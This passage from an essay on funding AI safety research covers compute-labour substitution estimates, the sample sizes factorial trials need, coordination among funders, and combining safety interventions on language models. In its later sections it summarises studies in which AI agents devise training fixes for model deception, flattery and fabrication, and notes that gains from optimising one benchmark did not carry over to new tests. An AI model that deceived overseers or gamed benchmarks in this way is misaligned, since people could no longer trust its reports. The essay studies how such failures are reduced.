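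The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. That gives 25 observations, although the main regressions use 27. The method is an adoption test that uses prices. A company that wants the most research for its money will buy more computing power per employee as computing power gets cheaper relative to wages. If the ratio of computing power to employees changes by a larger percentage than the relative price does, the elasticity of substitution is above 1.

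Whitfill and Wu fit two models. One uses computing power, and the other uses the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest AI models, on the view that ideas need testing at close to full size. The two measures differ because computing power became cheaper while the largest AI models grew.

The elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour can depend heavily on how computing power is measured. Suppose wages stay the same, computing power becomes ten times cheaper, the largest models need a hundred times as much of it, and companies buy a hundred times as much research computing power per employee. Measured in raw computing power, a tenfold fall in relative price brings a hundredfold rise in the ratio of computing power to employees, so the elasticity is 2. Measured in full-size experiments, each experiment costs ten times as much, yet companies run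 the same number per employee, so the elasticity is zero.

The estimates show the same gap, and it persists when Whitfill and Wu change the sample or method:

| Sample or method | Raw computing power | Full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different price of computing power | 0.89 | −0.13 |
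| Local wages as the outside variable | 2.77 | 0.13 |

A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, so Whitfill and Wu read the estimate of −0.10 as zero. Its standard error is 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data, so values up to about 0.7 remain plausible. They describe all the variations as qualitatively similar, but the raw-computing model's estimates include both 2.58 and 0.89, so even that model does not reliably give an elasticity above 1.

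The last row follows the logic of Athey and Stern. If researchers become more productive for an unobserved reason, wages and computing power per employee might both rise, and the analyst would mistake this for substitution. Whitfill and Wu therefore use the general level of skilled wages near each company, which should affect its mix of inputs only through the wages it has to pay, and the results barely change.

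The data are a bigger worry, because nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power goes to research. Whitfill and Wu assume it is always a third of what goes to training, a figure based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The elasticity is unaffected if the true fraction is different but constant, but if the fraction changed, both estimates could be wrong. The estimate for full-size experiments is less reliable still, because a fixed fraction implies that each company could run the same number of them every year. The data therefore can't show how companies respond when experiments become more expensive, and the estimate depends only on how the number of employees moved with wages and the price of computing power. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong for this reason.

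### Salaries or computing power

The two estimates have very different consequences for a funder choosing between salaries and computing power. Suppose the inputs are equally important and one is four times as scarce as the other. With the constant-elasticity function described earlier, the scarce input earns about 1.7 times the return of the other at an elasticity of 2.58, and about 7 times at 0.7. This ratio grows without limit as the elasticity approaches zero.

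With the earlier stocks of 80 and 20 and an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, ten more units of the scarce input add 6.5 to the payoff, and ten more of the plentiful input add 4.0. When the elasticity is near zero, ten more units of the scarce input add 10, and ten more of the plentiful input add nothing.

When the inputs are not equally important, different estimates can favour funding different inputs. Suppose computing power has twice the weight of the other input, as in the earlier example, and the stocks are again 80 and 20. An elasticity of 2.58 then favours buying more computing power, while one near zero favours spending on salaries.

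Which of the two models fits better probably depends on the research. Research that can be done on small AI systems is closer to the raw-computing case, and careful experimental design can replace some of the computing power. Research that has to test the newest and largest systems is closer to the other case, because the same computing power runs fewer experiments as the systems grow. In the invented example above, a grant that paid for ten full-size experiments at the start would pay for one at the end.

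All these figures concern AI research in general. The headcounts behind them do not separate researchers from operations staff, or safety researchers from other researchers. Outside safety groups also face different conditions from a company that owns its models, and policy work needs very little computing power.

Work from 2026 has not replaced the estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that tasks within AI research have an elasticity below 1 and leaves a full treatment of computing power to later work.

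Cunningham and colleagues also separate computing power used for experiments from computing power used to run AI systems that do research. Whitfill and Wu could ignore the second use because they assumed that AI did no research before 2025. A funder can now spend money on human researchers, computing power for experiments, or computing power for AI systems that do something close to human labour. There are no public data on how much the companies spend running AI systems for research.

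The companies could supply much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems, with researchers and engineers listed separately. To estimate the elasticity, they suggest surveying research managers or randomly allocating computing power to teams. Random allocation would remove the problem shared by all the studies above, because a team's share of computing power would no longer depend on how good the team is.

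## What controlled experiments show

In the studies of firms, managers chose their own practices, so good management could explain both the practices and the results. An experimenter avoids this problem by assigning practices at random. In a two-by-two trial of practices A and B, one group gets neither, one gets only A, one gets only B and one gets both. If the groups are large, they differ only in the practices they were assigned, so the experimenter can estimate the interaction from the four groups' average results, without the outside information that Athey and Stern's method needs.

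Suppose the groups score 100 with neither measure, 103 with A, 104 with B and 115 with both. A adds 3 on its own and 11 when B is already in place. The interaction is the difference, 8, which matches the sum used for firms, 115 + 100 − 103 − 104 = 8. If the measures did not interact, the group with both would have scored 107.

All four groups are necessary. Without the group that gets only B, we would know that A and B together beat A alone by 12, but not whether B would also add 12 without A.

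### Why interactions need large samples

The main effect of A is the average of its effects with and without B, which is 7 in this example. To estimate it, the researcher compares the half of the sample that got A with the half that did not. If there are N participants and their scores have a variance of V, each half's average has a variance of 2V/N, so the difference between them has a variance of 4V/N. To estimate the interaction, the researcher adds and subtracts the averages of the four groups, each a quarter of the sample. Each of these averages has a variance of 4V/N, so the estimate has a variance of 16V/N. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is twice as large for the interaction as for the main effect.

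Halving a standard error takes four times the sample, so estimating an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many participants as estimating the main effect, and estimating an interaction half as large takes sixteen times as many. The first three rows of the table come from the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

| Effect of A without B | Effect of A with B | Main effect | Interaction | Sample needed, compared with the main effect |
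|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | The same |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 18 | 22 | 20 | 4 | 100 times |

According to the medical methods article *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, a trial with a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations needs 664 people in total to detect an interaction of 0.6, 2,656 to detect one of 0.3, and 10,624 to detect one of 0.15.

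The first row of the table describes strict requirements. The testing programme and the rule brought a benefit of 8 together and nothing separately, so each has a main effect of 4 and the interaction is 8. A trial large enough to show that testing works on average would also show that it works only with the rule. Interactions between layered safeguards are harder to detect. Safeguard A removed 10 points of risk alone and 4 with B in place, which gives a main effect of 7 and an interaction of −6. Detecting that interaction takes about five times the sample needed to detect the main effect.

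Most trials are far smaller. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When it detects one, the estimate is on average more than three times the true value, because only an overestimate is large enough to be statistically significant. A funder should expect many published interactions to be exaggerated, and a trial that finds no interaction is usually weak evidence that none exists.

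The statistics blog Data Colada describes a common mistake that makes small studies seem to succeed. Researchers find a significant effect in one condition but not in the other, and report an interaction. Suppose A's estimated effect is 3 without B and 5 with B, each with a standard error of 2. Only the second is significant by the usual test, but the difference between them is 2 with a standard error of 2.8, so it could easily be due to chance.

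### Bundles and parts

The best-known trial to find complements took place in Tanzanian schools. *Inputs, Incentives, and Complementarities in Education* (Mbiti, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2019) compared schools that received grants, teacher incentive payments, both or neither. J-PAL's *More School Resources, Better Teacher Incentives, or Both to Improve Student Learning* gives the sample as 350 primary schools. After two years the grants alone had no effect on test scores, and there was some evidence that the incentives alone raised them. The two together raised scores significantly, and by significantly more than the sum of the separate effects. This last comparison tests the interaction directly, so the finding doesn't depend on the mistake Data Colada describes. With only 350 schools, though, the size of the interaction may be overstated even if its sign is right.

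How a funder should use such a result depends on what is already in place. As an invented example, suppose grants alone add 0 to scores, incentives alone add 2, and both together add 6. Suppose also that incentives cost 1 unit of money per school.

- Where schools have neither, incentives return 2 per unit of money, and the bundle returns more than that if the grant costs less than 2.
- Where the government already pays for grants, the funder should pay only for incentives, which then return 6 per unit.
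- A funder who pays for grants where teachers have no incentives gets nothing.

Mbiti and colleagues point out that spending on school inputs is the default policy, and suggest that adding better teacher incentives could make existing public spending much more cost-effective. A government that had tested only grants would have correctly concluded that grants alone did no good, and might have cut the input that makes incentives work.

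*Unpacking a multi-faceted program to build sustainable income for the very poor*, by Banerjee, Karlan and colleagues, tested whether one part of an anti-poverty programme in Ghana would work as well as the whole. The full programme gave very poor households a productive asset, training, cash transfers, coaching and help with saving, and had been found to build lasting income. Giving households only the asset did not work as well, while giving them access to a savings account, with somebody to collect the deposits, matched the full programme only for a short time.

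An earlier working paper by Banerjee and colleagues reported that savings access did not have similar effects. The two abstracts disagree less than they seem to, because a benefit that fades can count as a success or a failure depending on when the researcher measures it. A funder who had run a short trial might have replaced the programme with its cheapest part.

These results show that the asset alone can't replace the full programme, but they don't show that the parts are complements, because unrelated benefits also add up. The results also don't settle which is the better use of money, because the asset alone costs less. Suppose the full programme costs 10 per household and raises income by 10, while the asset costs 4. With a budget of 40, the full programme would raise total income by 40. The asset alone would raise it by 30 if each household gained 3, but by 50 if each gained 5, even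 though that is half of what a household gains from the full programme.

A complete test of five components would need 32 groups, one for each combination. A funder who only wants to trim the bundle needs seven. One group gets every component, one gets none, and each of the other five gets all but one. This design shows which components the funder can drop. Testing each component alone measures its effect without the others, which tends to make every component look dispensable when they are complements.

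### When the lowest contribution sets everyone's payoff

In the school and poverty trials, one organisation delivered the whole bundle, but separate funders of complementary inputs also have to guess what the others will do. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty*, studied this problem in the laboratory with a weakest-link game. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. The player earns 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number picked in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number.

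Each player earns $1.30 if everybody picks 7 and 70 cents if everybody picks 1. Any outcome in which everybody picks the same number from 1 to 7 is stable, because a player who switches alone always earns less. Somebody who picks 7 while another player picks 1 earns only 10 cents.

Groups of 14 to 16 people fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there, while pairs who played together repeatedly mostly reached 7. The payoff table was the same for both, so the difference came from group size.

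This is unsurprising given the payoffs. If the others all pick either 1 or 7, each step up from 1 to 7 costs a player 10 cents for certain and brings 20 cents only if all the others pick 7. Picking 7 is therefore worthwhile if the chance that they all do so is above 50%. In a pair, a player needs to be only 50% confident that the partner will pick 7, but in a group of 15 whose members choose independently, the player needs to be about 95% confident in each of the others.

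Players in the game know all the payoffs, and nobody gains from another player's loss. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, notes that the players were uncertain only about one another's choices. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern to this uncertainty and to players adapting to what they have seen. Standard ways of choosing among stable outcomes do not explain it.

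Two foundations that each hold one required input are therefore in a much better position than ten. With five funders, each needs to be 84% confident that each of the other four will pay, under the game's payoffs. The simplest remedy is for one funder to pay for the complete set. If no funder can afford that, each can promise to pay only if all the others do, which removes the risk of paying alone. Funders of an evaluation programme that needs a testing team, computing power, access to models and a regulator could make such promises before anybody spends money.

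Safety funders also have some advantages over the players. They can talk to each other, and the benefit of contributing may be much larger than the cost. In the game, a step's benefit is twice its cost. If it were a hundred times the cost, a funder would need only a 1% chance that everybody else contributes, which in a group of 15 means being 72% confident in each of the others. Economists disagree about how often groups outside the laboratory get stuck like this.

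### Combining interventions on one AI model

Experiments on AI models have an advantage over experiments on schools because a researcher can copy the model and apply safeguard A to one copy, B to another and both to a third. The researcher has to decide in advance what independence would predict. In the earlier example, A alone cut a 20% failure rate to 10%, and B alone cut it to 8%. If independence means that each safeguard removes the same share of failures with or without the other, rather than the same number of percentage points, the two together should leave a rate of 4%. A rate of 2% would mean that they strengthen each other, and a rate of 8% would mean that A adds nothing to B.

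*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of combinations. It applied pairs of methods from three families, 417 combinations in all, mainly to Llama 3 8B, a small model by today's standards. Knowledge editing changes a model's answer to a factual question. Unlearning removes knowledge, in this case about hazardous biology and hacking. Compression makes a model cheaper to run by deleting some of its weights or storing the weights less precisely.

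Compression made both editing and unlearning less effective. Edits decayed as compression increased, steeply at 4 bits or fewer per weight. Standard question-answering scores poorly predicted whether two methods would work together, so a developer who checked only general ability could miss the damage.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues measured how well a pair of interventions performs in either order and how much the order matters. They did not set out to compare the joint effect with an independent prediction. For editing and compression, the interaction is still easy to calculate if compression alone never produces the edited answer. If the edited answer appears 0% of the time in the original model, 0% after compression, 90% after editing and 60% after both, the interaction is 60 + 0 − 90 − 0 = −30 points, all of it damage to the edit. This reasoning does not extend to two safeguards that both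 reduce the same failure, because each would have an effect alone.

Order also mattered. Deleting weights before editing generally worked better than the reverse. Of two methods for storing weights less precisely, one worked better after the edit and the other before it. The formula c × x1 × x2 cannot represent this because it depends only on the amount of each input. A trial of two methods on one model should therefore have five groups: neither, A, B, A then B, and B then A.

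Companies compress nearly all the models they release, so if researchers test unlearning methods only on uncompressed models, the results may overstate the benefit of funding those methods. Testing on compressed models too costs little compared with the grant.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes using AI agents to find training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. In most of the work, each set of agents tackled one failure in a small open model. The best methods reduced the target failure in every case, but all ten also lowered scores on a test of following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. These drops were within the study's allowed margin of error, so its check could rule out a large decline but not a smaller real one.

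In another experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Since fixing one failure can worsen another, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best method scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model after its full safety training. Joint repair is therefore possible, but the experiment did not compare it with ten separate repairs applied one after another, so it does not show whether the joint effect is larger than, equal to or smaller than the independent prediction.

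A proper trial of two safeguards would cost little. If the failure rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, a researcher would need about 12 runs in each of the four groups, or 48 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 5 points. At half an hour each, the length of a run in Chen and colleagues' study, the trial would take one day on one graphics processor (GPU). The result would hold only for that model and that test, but a funder could repeat the trial on other models for less than the price of a workshop.

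### Cheap research labour and scarce judgement

The same study bears on which input to safety research will be scarce. Earlier in 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, described human researchers as the bottleneck because there were far more promising directions than people to pursue them. In that paper, AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as supervisor. Chen and colleagues extended the comparison between agents and humans to the ten failures. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing methods, training the model and sharing results.

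For comparison, 28 researchers with a year or more of experience in technical AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose methods. Together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, and the researchers closed 20%. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing power that trains the model, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

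The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score is the best of about 150 noisy attempts, so it is biased upwards. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the contest as a direct comparison.

They also ran a test close to a two-by-two trial. Thirty runs started from a human researcher's idea, and in another thirty the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. If the same held for deception alone, the four results would be 0% with neither, 20% with human ideas alone, 85% with agents alone and 85% with both. The interaction would be 85 + 0 − 20 − 85 = −20 points, which makes the ideas and the agents substitutes on this task. The figures come from different set-ups, so this estimate is rough, but it counts against paying people to suggest starting points for agents that have a clear score to improve.

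People still supplied the score that the agents optimised. They chose and validated the benchmarks, which are standard tests of each failure, and the agents had nothing to optimise for failures that have no benchmark. The score is a geometric mean of the gains on three to five benchmarks, so a method must improve on every benchmark to score above zero. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scores zero, while one that closes a third of the gap on each scores a third. When agents optimised a single benchmark instead, the improvement did not carry over to new tests.

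Judging what to work on may be another such input. Suppose a useful result is worth $2,000 and needs 10 hours of experimental work and 2 hours of an experienced researcher's judgement, in fixed proportions. One more hour of judgement, combined with 5 more hours of experimental work, then produces half a result, worth $1,000. If experimental work costs $150 an hour, those 5 hours cost $750 and the hour of judgement is worth $250. If it costs $4 an hour, they cost $20 and the hour of judgement is worth $980, nearly four times as much. A funder in this position should pay for senior reviewers and benchmark builders, and should expect their pay to rise.

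That conclusion depends on the two inputs being complements and on AI being unable to supply the judgement. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested the second condition in *TASTE*. They asked experienced safety researchers to compare research proposals, and kept 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly preferred. They estimate that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all models were statistically close to the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

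With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the rankings among models mean little. The labels are also researchers' opinions, and nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded. Before discussing their choices, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Discussing in pairs and dropping less confident judgements raised this to 68%. Human judgement is therefore also scarce, and a funder may get more from it by paying reviewers to discuss proposals with each other than by hiring more reviewers to score alone.

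Other results suggest the shortage may not last. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured skill at designing experiments for a problem already chosen. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model chose the experiments and a separate coding agent carried them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing power (a compute multiplier of 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.4) and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The two benchmarks don't conflict, because in TasteVal a model sees the results of each experiment and can correct itself, while in TASTE it judges a proposal that nobody has tried.

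Skill at designing experiments also changes the return on computing power. If that skill doubles, each GPU-hour accomplishes as much as two did before. An additional hour may then be more or less valuable, depending on how fast returns diminish. The same was true of the inputs that were complements in producing safety work but substitutes in reducing risk.

None of these studies varied agents and human judgement independently. A funder could do this by giving some research teams agents, some expert reviewers, some both and some neither, and having outside experts score the results without knowing which team produced them. If agents improved scores by half a standard deviation on average, and the interaction between agents and reviewers were half that size, the trial would need about 2,000 teams for an 80% chance of detecting the interaction. If each team's work were useless without a reviewer,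 it would need only about 125.
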